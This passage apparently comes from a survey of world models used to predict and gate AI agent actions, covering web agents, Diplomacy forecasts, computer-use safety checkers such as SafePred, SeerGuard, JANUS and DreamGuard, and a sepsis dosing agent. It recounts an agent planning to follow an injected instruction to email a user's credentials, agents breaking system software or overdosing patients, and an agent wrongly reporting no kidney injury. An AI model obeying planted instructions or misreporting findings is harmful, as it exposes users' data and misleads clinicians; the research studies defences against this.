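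This task is narrower than predicting what a website will do, because it only requires predicting whether the benchmark will return a success message or an error, and each request involves a single step. The same model proposes and checks each call, so a misunderstanding of the request can affect both the call and the prediction.

### Sending weak proposals back

Refusal leaves the user with nothing. WAC, the web agent built by Shen and colleagues, asks for better proposals first:

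1. A language model decides whether the proposer needs advice on the current page. If so, the world model suggests what to do next.
2. The proposer generates several actions, and a filter removes the clearly unreasonable ones.
3. The world model describes the page that would follow each remaining action. It looks only one step ahead.
4. A judge model answers fixed questions about each predicted page. The software converts the answers into a score of 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial completion or 1 for completion.
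5. If the best score reaches a threshold, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, the proposer receives the rejected actions and the judge's reasons, and tries again.

After a maximum number of rounds, the agent takes the highest-scoring action even if its score is still below the threshold. The gate can therefore delay a bad action but not block it. For a purchase or deletion, a developer would need to replace this last step with a refusal or a request for human help.

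Shen and colleagues tested WAC on 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, which uses working copies of shopping, classified-ad and forum sites. WAC completed 24.5% of the tasks, while WebDreamer and an agent with no simulation each completed 22.7%. The difference is about four tasks, which could easily be due to chance. On 300 tasks on live websites, WAC completed 16.0%, WebDreamer 14.7% and the agent with no simulation 12.7%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is again four tasks, and the grader was a language model that agrees with human graders 85% of the time.

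A test of WAC's parts on 56 classified-ad tasks found only small differences. The agent with no simulation completed 17 tasks and WebDreamer completed 18. Adding the feedback loop brought the total to 19, and adding the world model's advice brought it to 20. Simulation helped more with another language model, GLM-4.5v, which completed 12 tasks without it, 19 with WebDreamer and 21 with WAC. The evidence for simulating actions is therefore somewhat stronger than the evidence for the feedback loop.

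Feedback may still save some computation. If the proposer generates five actions, one round takes five simulations and five judgements before the agent clicks anything. A version of WAC that started with a single proposal and relied on feedback to improve it also completed 20 of the 56 tasks.

### When the agent decides how to use a prediction

In the systems above, fixed software controls when to simulate and how to use the result. Qian and colleagues left these decisions to the agent, and most models did worse even with an exact simulator. Too little use of the simulator doesn't fully explain this. The rates below 1% came from questions about images, while use in the interactive tasks ranged from 7% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 99.6% for Llama-4-Maverick.

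Access to a good simulator can help a model, but it doesn't always. Llama-4-Maverick's average success rate fell from 35% to 27% when it had the simulator, a larger drop than the 5% in the paper's abstract. GPT-5 used the simulator in 21% of cases, and its average rose only from 47% to 48%. Its success rate rose more in FrozenLake, a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling in, from 77% to 89%.

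In some failures, agents simulated repeatedly and kept changing their plans without making progress. Agents succeeded less often when they made more simulator calls, though harder tasks may simply lead to more calls. On image questions, models often simulated only the answer they already favoured, so a plausible simulation could reinforce a wrong answer. Qian and colleagues recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing them, which WebDreamer's fixed procedure already does. They did not test web pages, so the size of the effect on websites is unknown.

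Another option is to let the agent see only predictions that are likely to be right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*, tested this in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld (the SciWorld of the table above). The agent drafts an action, and the world model predicts its result. The software then calculates a confidence score from the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that the world model gave to the n tokens (words or parts of words) in its prediction:

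q = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If q reaches a threshold, the agent sees the prediction and chooses its action again. Otherwise, it chooses without one. The check remains advisory.

With Gemma-4-26B as both agent and world model, filtering raised success in all four comparisons. In one ScienceWorld comparison, the agent completed 44.4% of tasks without a world model, 46.7% with all predictions and 52.2% with only the confident ones. Filtering also helped GPT-5.4-mini in all four comparisons, but the agent did better than it had without a world model in only two, and the confidence intervals overlapped in all four. A stronger agent can already work out many consequences, so it has less to gain from the predictions.

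Confidence is also an imperfect guide to accuracy. Because q averages over the whole prediction, one doubtful token has little effect on it. Suppose a predicted page has 100 tokens with a probability of 0.99 each and one with a probability of 0.3. The score is still about 0.98, even if the doubtful token determines whether the product is shown as in stock.

Better predictions don't necessarily lead to better decisions. Zhang and colleagues gave the world model a memory of real actions and their results, then tested the effect of erasing that memory before each new sequence or task. In ScienceWorld, exact-match accuracy dropped from 51.6% to 20.7%, but the agents' success rate fell by only about one percentage point. Many wrong predictions were harmless because they didn't change the agent's action, or because the agent could correct the mistake afterwards, which it can't do when the action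 is a payment.

### Other people's choices

The shop and household simulations change only when the agent acts, but real websites also change because of other people. In an online auction, for example, a world model may correctly predict that the agent's bid will take the lead, but someone else can outbid the agent a second later.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* measured how much this matters in Diplomacy, the game mentioned earlier, in which seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets and all the orders take effect together. The researchers fine-tuned language models on records of human games to predict the next board position. In one condition, the model received every player's orders, and in the other it received only the agent's, as it would when checking a real proposal.

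| Share of boards predicted exactly | All orders known | Only the agent's orders known |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, all phases | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, movement phases only | 30.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-6-Sol without fine-tuning, all phases | 40.5% | 7.5% |

This test is strict because a single misplaced unit makes the whole board count as wrong. Even so, the fine-tuned model did no better in movement phases than a simple rule that scored 1.9% by assuming the agent's orders succeed and nobody else moves.

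A simple formula shows where the difficulty comes from. The probability of an outcome, given the agent's action, is

P(outcome | my action) = Σ P(others' actions | my action) × P(outcome | everyone's actions)

The sum runs over everything the other players might do, and each probability also depends on the history of the game. The first factor describes what the other players will choose, which depends partly on intentions that records don't show. The second describes how the world works, which a model can learn from records.

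The researchers then let an agent plan whole games inside the language model and replayed its orders in the real game engine. An agent succeeded if, after ten phases, it still had at least its initial number of supply centres, the territories that players compete for. When the model knew only the agent's orders, the agent succeeded more often inside the fine-tuned models and GPT-6-Sol than in the engine. But when replayed in the engine, those plans succeeded far less often than plans made there. The agent had planned its later moves around the opponents' responses that the model predicted, and the opponents in the engine responded differently.

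Such predictions can be too optimistic. Suppose an agent can buy either the last seat on a cheap flight or one of many seats on a more expensive flight. In this invented example, the chance of getting a seat before other buyers take it is 60% on the cheap flight and 95% on the expensive one. A world model that predicts only the most likely page will show a booking confirmation for both. A gate that relies on this prediction will approve either purchase, and an agent comparing the two will choose the cheap flight without accounting for the 40% chance of losing the seat.

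Comparing actions is also difficult because the model may predict different behaviour by other people for each action. The study tested this by changing the agent's orders in ways that made no difference to the next board. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B still predicted a difference in 59.6% of these cases, or 29.4% when it was given the other players' orders. A checker with this fault might rank one purchase above another only because it predicted more competing buyers for the second.

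More data and larger models did little to improve predictions in the phases where players' moves interact. Training the Qwen model to also predict the other players' behaviour raised its overall score only from 20.8% to 22.9%. The problem is smaller when the agent's own action largely determines the result. In records from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events, knowing the other traders' orders barely improved predictions when the agent's own large order drove the price.

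The study recommends planning for a range of actions other people might take instead of relying on a single guess. In the flight example, the world model would simulate each purchase many times, varying how other buyers behave, and the gate would compare the success rates. If the simulated buyers behaved realistically, those rates would be close to 60% and 95%. The Diplomacy results suggest that current models would have difficulty simulating buyers realistically.

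## Computer-use agents: predicting harm and blocking the action

A computer-use agent is a language model that operates a whole desktop computer. It can edit files, type commands, send email and change system settings, and some of its mistakes cause no visible trouble until much later. *SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent setting up a Python project that doesn't run on the installed version of Python. To fix this, the agent may change the version that the whole computer uses. The project then runs, but the package manager and other important services that depended on the old version stop working. Repairing them may require reinstalling the operating system.

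A checker that uses only the current screen and the proposed action will probably approve the change, because it fixes the immediate problem. Chen and colleagues built SafePred, which checks actions by their predicted consequences.

### How SafePred checks an action

Before the agent starts, a language model reads the safety documents for the task, extracts the rules and merges duplicates. Chen and colleagues add a general rule that every action must help with the user's task, so the checker blocks useless actions as well as dangerous ones.

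The check then works as follows:

1. The agent proposes one or more actions. In the experiments it proposed one at a time.
2. A world model, which here is a language model with a long prompt, receives the proposed action, a text outline of the screen, the user's request, the safety rules, the agent's plan and up to seven recent steps.
3. The world model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen. It also writes a long-term prediction of whether the action will advance the task, obstruct later steps or cause something that can't be undone.
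4. The world model lists the safety rules that these consequences would break, and the software converts the list into a risk score.
5. If the score is no higher than a threshold, which is 0.7 in the published examples, the agent carries out the action. Otherwise, the agent receives an explanation and a suggested alternative, revises its plan and proposes again.

The long-term prediction is a single judgement about the rest of the task. Chen and colleagues decided against simulating one screen after another because errors accumulate and an attacker can change the environment at any point. The check is binding and the number of attempts is limited, but the published algorithm doesn't specify what to do when the attempts run out.

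In one test, a user asked an agent to set tab stops in a document that contained a prompt injection, which is an instruction planted where an agent will read it. The injected message told AI agents to email the user's login credentials to an assistant. The agent planned to send the email before starting on the formatting. The world model predicted that the email would go out, found that this would break two rules, and gave the action a score of 0.8. On its next attempt, the agent ignored the message and opened the formatting menu.

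The general rule about helping with the task also catches harmless failures. Another agent kept reopening the same bookmark dialog without making progress, so the checker blocked the next attempt and suggested looking in the bookmark manager.

### What SafePred prevented

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as the agent and the stronger Qwen3-Max as the world model. They used 100 desktop tasks from OS-Harm, which includes prompt injections and the agent's own harmful mistakes, and 84 web tasks from WASP, all of which contain prompt injections. They compared SafePred with an agent that just had the safety rules in its prompt, and with HarmonyGuard, which checks the current action without predicting its consequences.

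| | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed the task | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on all four measures, but much of the safety improvement on WASP didn't require predictions. The agent followed the rules in 46 of the 84 tasks with no check, in 75 when it could read the rules, and in 82 with SafePred. SafePred's larger advantage is in completing tasks. Giving the agent the rules made it slightly less successful on both benchmarks, whereas SafePred's feedback helped it return to the user's request.

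A language model judged whether the agent followed the rules on both benchmarks and whether it completed the OS-Harm tasks. Fixed scoring rules determined whether it completed the WASP tasks. If the judge and the checker both overlook the same kind of harm, the task counts as safe.

There is much less evidence on delayed harm. Chen and colleagues identified 44 OS-Harm tasks with long-term risks, such as insecure code or changes that make later problems harder to detect. The agent followed the rules in 41 of these with no check, and SafePred raised this to 44. The main argument for predicting long-term consequences therefore rests on an improvement in three tasks. A general safety prompt also raised the number to 44, but the agent then completed only one of the tasks.

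The paper says the agent completed 35.0% of these 44 tasks with SafePred, but that is the rate for all 100 tasks, and 35.0% of 44 isn't a whole number. The paper's other totals imply that the agent completed 11 of the 44, compared with 10 without a check. The table below uses 11 and gives the other percentages as numbers of tasks.

| Version, on 44 tasks with long-term risks | Followed the rules | Completed |
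|---|---|---|
| No check | 41 | 10 |
| SafePred | 44 | 11 |
| Without long-term prediction | 41 | 10 |
| Without short-term prediction | 42 | 8 |
| Without plan revision | 41 | 9 |
| Without feedback on the blocked action | 44 | 7 |

Removing the long-term prediction eliminated the benefit, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, although differences this small could be due to chance. Removing the feedback on the blocked action left safety unchanged but reduced completed tasks from 11 to 7. Blocking an action seems to be enough to prevent the harm, while the feedback helps the agent find another way to do the task.

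Predictions made little difference when the checkers only had to label single steps in recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred labeled 90.6% of steps correctly, compared with 89.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an OpenAI guard model that makes no explicit prediction. SafePred wrongly flagged more of the safe steps (4.5% versus 2.5%), so it must have caught more of the unsafe ones to be more accurate overall, but the paper doesn't report how many. WASP contains only immediate risks, so long-term prediction had little opportunity to help.

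The choice of world model mattered more. With the two best models, the agent followed the rules in 98% and 99% of the OS-Harm tasks and completed 38% and 35%. With the other four, it followed the rules in 92% to 94% and completed 19% to 24%, close to the 22% it completed with no check. One of these four was SafePred-8B, a small model that Chen and colleagues trained on about 1,500 predictions by larger models. Those predictions came from OS-Harm itself, so the 94% rule-following rate with SafePred-8B may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar tasks.

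SafePred also increased average token use per OS-Harm task from about 133,000 to 248,000 and roughly tripled the time each task took. HarmonyGuard took just as long as SafePred but used 159,000 tokens.

### Training smaller models to recognize harm

A small model can be cheaper to run, but it has to learn both to predict consequences and to recognize which are harmful. In *SeerGuard*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) show that these are separate skills. They compared three versions of the same eight-billion-parameter model on recorded phone sessions. The original version detected 64% of the unsafe sessions. A version trained only to predict the next screen detected 51%. Their version, trained on both next screens and safety labels, detected 79%.

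SeerGuard uses this last version to check agents that operate phones. It first screens the user's request, then predicts in words what each tap or swipe will do and labels the action safe or unsafe. Checking only the request would miss most of the danger, because 136 of the 150 high-risk tasks in the main test had instructions that looked harmless, such as a request to read the latest note, which contained a prompt injection.

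If SeerGuard labels an action unsafe, the task ends. This fallback is simple, but it stops many legitimate tasks. With GPT-5.1 as the agent, Yu and colleagues' published scores imply that SeerGuard reduced the share of high-risk tasks completed from about 37% to 13%, and the share of low-risk tasks completed from about 92% to 65%. SafePred's feedback might let the agent complete some of those low-risk tasks, though it would also give harmful actions more chances to pass.

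The forecast itself can also be trained to be useful to the checker. Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, train one model to summarize what is likely to happen next and then to judge whether the agent should continue. During training, the forecast earns a reward:

reward = (1 − λ) × similarity to what happened + λ × quality of the judgements based on it

The first term rewards accurate forecasts, and the second rewards forecasts that lead to correct safety labels. In one benchmark, the agent completed 68% of the harmless tasks with λ at 0.5, but 35% with λ at 0, when only similarity counted. More attacks also succeeded with λ at 0. A forecast can look accurate and still omit an important detail, as the predicted shop pages did when they lacked the right product.

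Xiong and colleagues measured how much their checker gained from its forecasts. Averaged over three benchmarks, 43.2% of attacks succeeded with no check and 7.2% with the full system. When the trained model had to judge without first writing a forecast, 12.3% succeeded. When it received a summary of what actually happened next, 5.2% did. So the content of the forecast mattered, but the checker stopped most of the otherwise successful attacks without one. The model had been trained to judge using a forecast, so part of the rise to 12.3% may reflect the unfamiliar format.

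All these checkers generate text before each decision, which takes time. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a small recurrent network, which updates a fixed-size summary of the run after each step. An embedding model first converts the text into numbers. The network then predicts the next internal state and calculates two scores, one for immediate harm and one for risk that has built up over several steps. For example, an agent might find a confidential file, move it to a shared folder and later create a public link, exposing the file through steps that each look routine.

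DreamGuard takes about 25 milliseconds per check. Scoring the predicted next state worked better than scoring the current one. On one benchmark, DreamGuard detected about as many unsafe runs with the prediction (77%) as without it (76%), but the prediction reduced the share of safe runs wrongly flagged from 25% to 10%.

To limit false alarms, Lin and colleagues set DreamGuard's thresholds using recordings of safe runs, much as was done for the UNISafe robot filter. On new runs from the benchmark used for training, DreamGuard detected 96.3% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the safe ones. With the same thresholds on AgentDojo, a benchmark with different tasks, it detected 76.9% of the unsafe runs and wrongly flagged 29.4% of the safe ones.

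Lin and colleagues also tested SafePred on four benchmarks of tool use. It detected only 15% to 38% of the unsafe runs and took 7 to 19 seconds per check. On the benchmark designed to test risk that builds up gradually, it flagged 44% of the safe runs and 37% of the unsafe ones, which is worse than guessing. Lin and colleagues developed a competing system, and SafePred was designed for screens rather than logs of tool calls. Still, these figures suggest that SafePred's results on OS-Harm and WASP may not carry over to other settings.

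### Does a binding prediction make agents safer?

Comparing a complete system with an unprotected agent doesn't show which part of the system helped. Zhao, Liu and colleagues therefore tested the steps from prediction to action separately in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026). They first varied the predictor's authority by comparing agents that had no predictor, agents that could consult one for advice, and agents that faced a binding check on each eligible action. After a block, the agent had to propose a new action, which went through the same check.

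The researchers tested four recent language models, each serving as both agent and predictor, on two benchmarks. HarnessAudit consists of digital work such as making reservations and filing reports. Its safety score falls when an agent uses unauthorized tools or records, or sends information to unauthorized destinations. IS-Bench simulates household tasks. Its strictest measure is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task and passed the recorded safety checks.

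| Agent | Digital work, safety: no predictor | Advisory | Binding | Digital work, completion: no predictor | Binding | Household, safe success: no predictor | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
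| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The binding check raised all four models' safety scores on digital work by 3 to 10 points. Its effect on completion ranged from almost none for Gemini to an 8-point drop for GLM. On the household tasks, only Gemini's rate of safe success clearly rose, while GLM's fell. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate fell slightly over all runs but rose from 29.4% to 31.6% when Zhao and colleagues excluded runs they couldn't evaluate.

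Advisory predictions lowered the digital safety score for two models and raised it for the other two. Agents consulted the predictor in at most 47% of digital runs and 16% of household runs, much as the agents discussed earlier often didn't use their world models. When they consulted it in digital runs, they usually changed their next action, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

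The trade-off between safety and completion remained when a different model made the predictions. Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen3.5-27B as the agent and used Gemini-3.7-Flash to make the binding predictions. The safety score rose from 78.8 to 81.5, while completion fell from 84.1 to 83.0. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor, safety rose from 77.4 to 81.1 and completion fell from 84.8 to 82.3. Both safety gains were smaller than the 8-point gain when Qwen checked itself. The Qwen agent's safety score without a predictor varied from 76.8 to 78.8 across these experiments, so a difference of a point or two is weak evidence of a real effect.

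The binding check also increased token use. An average digital task used about 135,000 tokens without a predictor and 850,000 with the binding check, 6.3 times as many. In the household tasks, usage rose from 45,000 to 141,000 tokens, or 3.2 times. Each check sends the history and the safety rules to the predictor again, and each blocked action requires another proposal and another check.

### How high accuracy can hide missed risks

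Zhao and colleagues next tested the predictions on recorded runs, so that the agent's response couldn't affect the result. Seven models received the history of a run so far and a proposed action, and predicted whether that action, or one a given number of steps later, would be risky and which safety rules it would break.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because most actions are safe. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 actions are risky, and compare two invented predictors.

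| Predictor | Risky actions detected | Safe actions wrongly flagged | Accuracy | Risk recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never gives a warning | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0% |
| Warns often | 40 of 50 | 90 of 950 | 90% | 80% |

Risk recall is the share of risky actions that the predictor detects. The first predictor is more accurate but useless as a checker. The second protects the user from most of the harm, although 90 of its 130 warnings are false.

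Zhao and colleagues found milder versions of this problem. Some models were fairly accurate overall but missed many risky actions or named the wrong rules. Some less accurate models stayed more consistent at detecting risks as they predicted further ahead. A developer who picks the most accurate predictor may therefore get a worse checker.

Recall fell sharply for several models when they predicted beyond the current action, even where accuracy stayed fairly stable, though some recovered at later steps. Predicting the intervening steps one at a time didn't reliably help. With the full safety rules, Qwen3.5-27B predicted the sixth action more accurately this way than directly, but it detected fewer of the risks.

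This test is hard because the predictor has to anticipate the agent's later choices as well as their effects, and get the timing right. If it predicts a data leak at the fourth step and the leak happens at the third, its predictions for both steps count as wrong. A gate often does not need this precision, because a warning that an action will soon lead to a leak is enough reason to block the action.

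Xiong and colleagues found a similar weakness even without requiring exact timing. On LPS-Bench, a test of long computer tasks, 49.8% of the attacks succeeded when their checker was given only the first quarter of a run, 27.9% when it was given half and 7.5% when it was given the whole run. On these tasks, the evidence of danger often appears only later in the run.

### Replacing the predictions with nonsense

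An accurate prediction helps only if it affects what happens next. To study how it does so, Zhao and colleagues kept the binding check but altered the feedback. In some runs, they removed the explanation, damaged its key words, or replaced it with filler or irrelevant text, such as a remark that the workspace contains several folders. All these versions kept the original judgement of whether the action was risky or safe, so the gate could still block the same proposals, but the agent no longer received a clear explanation.

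On digital work, irrelevant text raised the Qwen agent's safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered its task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a system can keep its safety gain without an informative explanation. The prediction's risk judgement still controlled the gate, so this doesn't show that the prediction was useless. In Chen and colleagues' experiment without feedback, the agent also remained safe but had more trouble finishing its work.

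Removing the explanation, damaging it or replacing it with irrelevant text also raised GLM's safety score and lowered its completion score. The same changes lowered both scores for Gemini, so Gemini seems to have made better use of the explanations.

A more drastic test reversed the risk judgement, so the gate blocked actions the predictor classified as safe and allowed those it classified as risky. The table shows the results alongside those of the ordinary check. It also includes runs in which the software tried each proposed action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment, and based the feedback on what happened there.

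| Feedback | Qwen: safety | Qwen: completion | GLM: safety | GLM: completion | Gemini: safety | Gemini: completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 76.8 | 83.6 | 64.4 | 85.7 | 69.5 | 88.1 |
| Ordinary prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 | 74.5 | 77.3 | 72.2 | 88.2 |
| Reversed prediction | 90.1 | 13.7 | 87.4 | 19.8 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 | 78.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 89.7 |

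Reversing the judgements produced the highest safety scores because the agents could do very little. The benchmark deducts points for violations, such as sending a report to the wrong person, which an agent can't commit if it can't send reports. The sharp drop in task completion shows that the gate's decisions had a large effect. It also shows that a safety score means little without the completion score.

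Qwen and GLM were no safer with sandbox feedback than with ordinary predictions, but Gemini's safety score rose by 10 points and its completion score by 1.5. Better information about consequences can therefore help at least some agents. Violations still occurred, even with Gemini. The sandbox tests one action at a time against the available safety checks, so a series of individually acceptable actions can still end in a violation.

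Records of individual runs show other ways a good warning can fail. In one household task, the agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a power strip. The checker blocked the first attempt and returned an instruction to switch off the strip. The agent tried, but the simulator returned an error because the strip couldn't be switched off. The agent then proposed pouring again. This time the predictor's output listed the strip as still on but rated the risk at 0.45, partly because pouring was essential to the task. That was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate allowed the action, and the run failed both the safety check and the task.

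A prediction of no risk can also make an agent overconfident. In one digital task, an agent consulted an advisory predictor before filing a compliance report. The predictor predicted no violations, and the agent filed the report unchanged. The benchmark later recorded a breach of a rule about access to other cases.

### How far the second study limits the first

Zhao and colleagues didn't repeat the OS-Harm and WASP experiments, so their results don't show that SafePred's were wrong. They too found that a binding prediction made agents safer in digital work. The disagreement is mainly about how much safer agents become and whether they can also complete more tasks.

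The choice of agents may explain part of the difference. GPT-4o completed only 22% of the OS-Harm tasks by itself, so feedback that got it out of a loop or back to the user's request could help a lot. The newer agents already scored between 84 and 90 out of 100 for completing digital work, so they had less room to improve with advice and could lose more when actions were blocked. Chen and colleagues also paired GPT-4o with a stronger predictor, whereas in Zhao and colleagues' main experiments the same model was both agent and predictor.

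WASP and HarnessAudit also involve different kinds of harm. A planted instruction on WASP usually has nothing to do with the user's request, so SafePred's general rule about helping with the task can catch it. Many HarnessAudit violations occur during legitimate work, for example when an agent reads a record its role doesn't allow it to see. Such an action may help with the task and still break a rule, so the predictor needs the exact rules on who may see what.

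The two papers also measure safety differently. Chen and colleagues asked a language model whether each whole task followed the rules, while HarnessAudit deducts points for violations. A rise from 87% to 99% on the first measure isn't comparable with a rise from 76.8 to 85.1 on the second.

Zhao and colleagues' results show that adding predictions to a capable agent doesn't always make it safer. In the household tasks, the binding check tripled the number of tokens used and clearly helped one agent in four. A developer would need to test the particular agent and predictor together and compare the results with those from a check that doesn't predict anything. This comparison is currently difficult for delayed harms like the Python upgrade because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the available benchmarks mostly test for immediate violations.

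## Medical treatment: checking advice against a learned patient model

Delayed harm is common in intensive care. Sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by infection, often lowers blood pressure dangerously. Doctors respond with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Both can raise blood pressure within hours, but too much fluid can later fill the lungs or damage the kidneys. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes SepsisAgent, a language model that simulates several doses on a learned model of the patient before recommending one.

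Every four hours, SepsisAgent picks one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, each ranging from none to very high. This gives 25 possible combinations.

### Learning from patients' records

The world model was trained on MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Wu and colleagues selected 20,092 intensive-care stays by adults with sepsis, about a third of whom died within 90 days. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, from up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it. Each step contains 42 variables, such as blood pressure, urine output and blood chemistry, along with the doses the doctors gave. Where a measurement was missing, the software filled the gap with the previous value, which may make some values look easier to predict than they are.

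A small recurrent network takes the patient's history and a candidate dose and predicts the patient's condition four hours later, including whether the patient will be on a ventilator. It also estimates the patient's risk of death within 90 days, based on 48 hours of treatment.

Given one patient who died and one who survived, the model assigned the higher risk to the one who died about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, it scored 94% for ventilation. The average error for the predicted measurements was 0.316, but this figure combines many variables, apparently after rescaling, so a doctor can't use it to judge how far off a blood pressure forecast is likely to be.

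All these figures compare forecasts with outcomes after the doses doctors actually gave. A checker also has to predict what would happen after a different dose. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, points out that accuracy on observed treatments doesn't show that a forecast will change in the right direction when the treatment changes.

### One decision in the simulator

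Wu and colleagues include a sample run for a 76-year-old man. On arrival, his mean blood pressure was 69.8 mmHg, above the guideline target of 65. His lactate, which rises when tissues get too little oxygen, was slightly high at 2.6 mmol/L. SepsisAgent proposed three levels of fluid, all without a vasopressor, and the world model returned a forecast for each.

| Fluid level | Mean blood pressure after 4 hours | Lactate | Urine over 4 hours |
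|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70.3 mmHg | 2.3 mmol/L | 56 mL |
| Medium | 80.7 mmHg | 2.8 mmol/L | 1,719 mL |
| Very high | 82.6 mmHg | 1.3 mmol/L | 679 mL |

SepsisAgent chose very high fluids because the forecast for that option had the best lactate and blood pressure. In the next update, lactate was 1.8 and blood pressure was 77.1, both worse than the forecast. This update was also simulated, as shown by a liver enzyme value of −10.7 units per litre, which is impossible in a real patient.

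The same model therefore seems to have produced two different forecasts for the same patient and dose. According to the paper, the agent receives the model's average prediction, but an average wouldn't change between identical queries, so the forecasts look more like random draws. The platelet count, which started at 151, was also forecast to be 59 with low fluids and 220 with medium fluids. If random variation is this large, choosing the best of three forecasts will tend to select one that looks good by chance, as happened in the planning systems described earlier.

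At hour 48, SepsisAgent again chose very high fluids. Creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, had risen from 0.9 mg/dL at hour 4 to 1.6, and urine output had fallen from 701 mL to 185 mL. Both changes can be signs of kidney trouble, yet the agent wrote that there was no evidence of acute kidney injury. The simulator then reported that the patient was well enough to leave intensive care.

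This check is advisory, because the language model decides which doses to simulate, reads the results and makes the final choice.

### Three language models with and without the simulator

Wu and colleagues first tested whether three existing language models made better decisions when they could use the simulator. In a third version of the test, the models also received a short summary of sepsis guidelines, with advice such as starting vasopressors if mean blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg after enough fluid.

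Nobody could try these recommendations on patients, so the researchers estimated their value from 725 recorded stays that they had kept out of training. This method, off-policy evaluation, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to make the choices that the model would have made:

weight = product over all steps of (probability that the model gives the recorded dose / probability that the doctors give it)

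estimated value = Σ (weight × patient's total reward) / Σ weight

Here the reward is high when a patient does well. The weights can become so uneven that a few patients determine most of the result. Suppose the doctors had a 25% chance of giving each recorded dose over 12 steps. If the model had a 50% chance of giving one patient the same dose at each step, that patient's weight is 2¹², or 4,096. A patient for whom the model's chance was also 25% has a weight of 1.

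The formula above is weighted importance sampling (WIS). A second version, WPDIS, applies the weights separately at each step, and a third, doubly robust (DR), adds a learned estimate of how good each action is. Higher is better for all three. The last column of the table shows how often the model gave a high vasopressor dose to a patient whose blood pressure was already high.

| | WIS | WPDIS | DR | Followed guidelines | Overdosing |
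|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' recorded decisions | 5.27 | 10.82 | 5.06 | 94.8% | 0.19% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 6.59 | 10.82 | 6.13 | 80.6% | 2.18% |
| with world model | 6.69 | 9.03 | 7.61 | 84.1% | 2.87% |
| with world model and guidelines | 5.21 | 17.09 | 7.31 | 94.0% | 1.60% |
| Gemini-3-Flash alone | 9.09 | 13.98 | 8.17 | 96.4% | 2.58% |
| with world model | 10.01 | 11.33 | 4.05 | 93.6% | 2.60% |
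| with world model and guidelines | 7.78 | 12.24 | 4.49 | 95.2% | 1.16% |
| o3 alone | 9.17 | 20.38 | 8.32 | 90.6% | 1.57% |
| with world model | 9.98 | 20.17 | 8.78 | 92.1% | 1.72% |
| with world model and guidelines | 10.27 | 22.95 | 9.46 | 96.9% | 0.24% |

With the world model alone, WIS rose and WPDIS fell for all three models. Gemini's DR score dropped by half while its WIS score improved. Estimates of the same decisions that disagree this much can't show whether patients would have done better. The published table also gives no confidence intervals.

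Wu and colleagues attribute the inconsistent results to greedy treatment, in which the language models chose doses that would quickly raise blood pressure in the simulation and gave too little weight to later harm from excess fluids or vasopressors. Four people trained in emergency medicine, two of them doctors, checked the failures in a sample of 241 stays. They confirmed overdosing in 7.1% of the stays with o3, 7.8% with Gemini and 10.3% with GPT-4.1-mini, all using the world model. The paper doesn't give the corresponding rates without the world model, so this review doesn't show how many of the overdoses it caused. In the table, all three language models overdosed more often with the world model, but the increase was very small for Gemini and o3.

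Adding the guidelines reduced overdosing in every model. But no version had the guidelines without the world model, so most of o3's improvement might have come from the guidelines alone.

The doctors' low scores are another reason for caution. Qwen3-4B, the small untrained model on which SepsisAgent is based, also scored higher than the doctors on all three value estimates, yet it broke the guidelines about four times as often and recommended overdoses eleven times as often. It is much more likely that the estimates are unreliable than that a small general-purpose model treats sepsis better than intensive-care doctors while ignoring their safety rules.

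### Training an agent to use the forecasts

Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B in three stages:

1. The model studied about 100,000 examples in which GPT-4.1 explained a patient's condition, predicted how it would develop and justified the dose that the doctor had given.
2. It imitated about 1,000 worked examples of proposing doses, simulating them and revising the choice. Each example ended with the doctor's actual dose.
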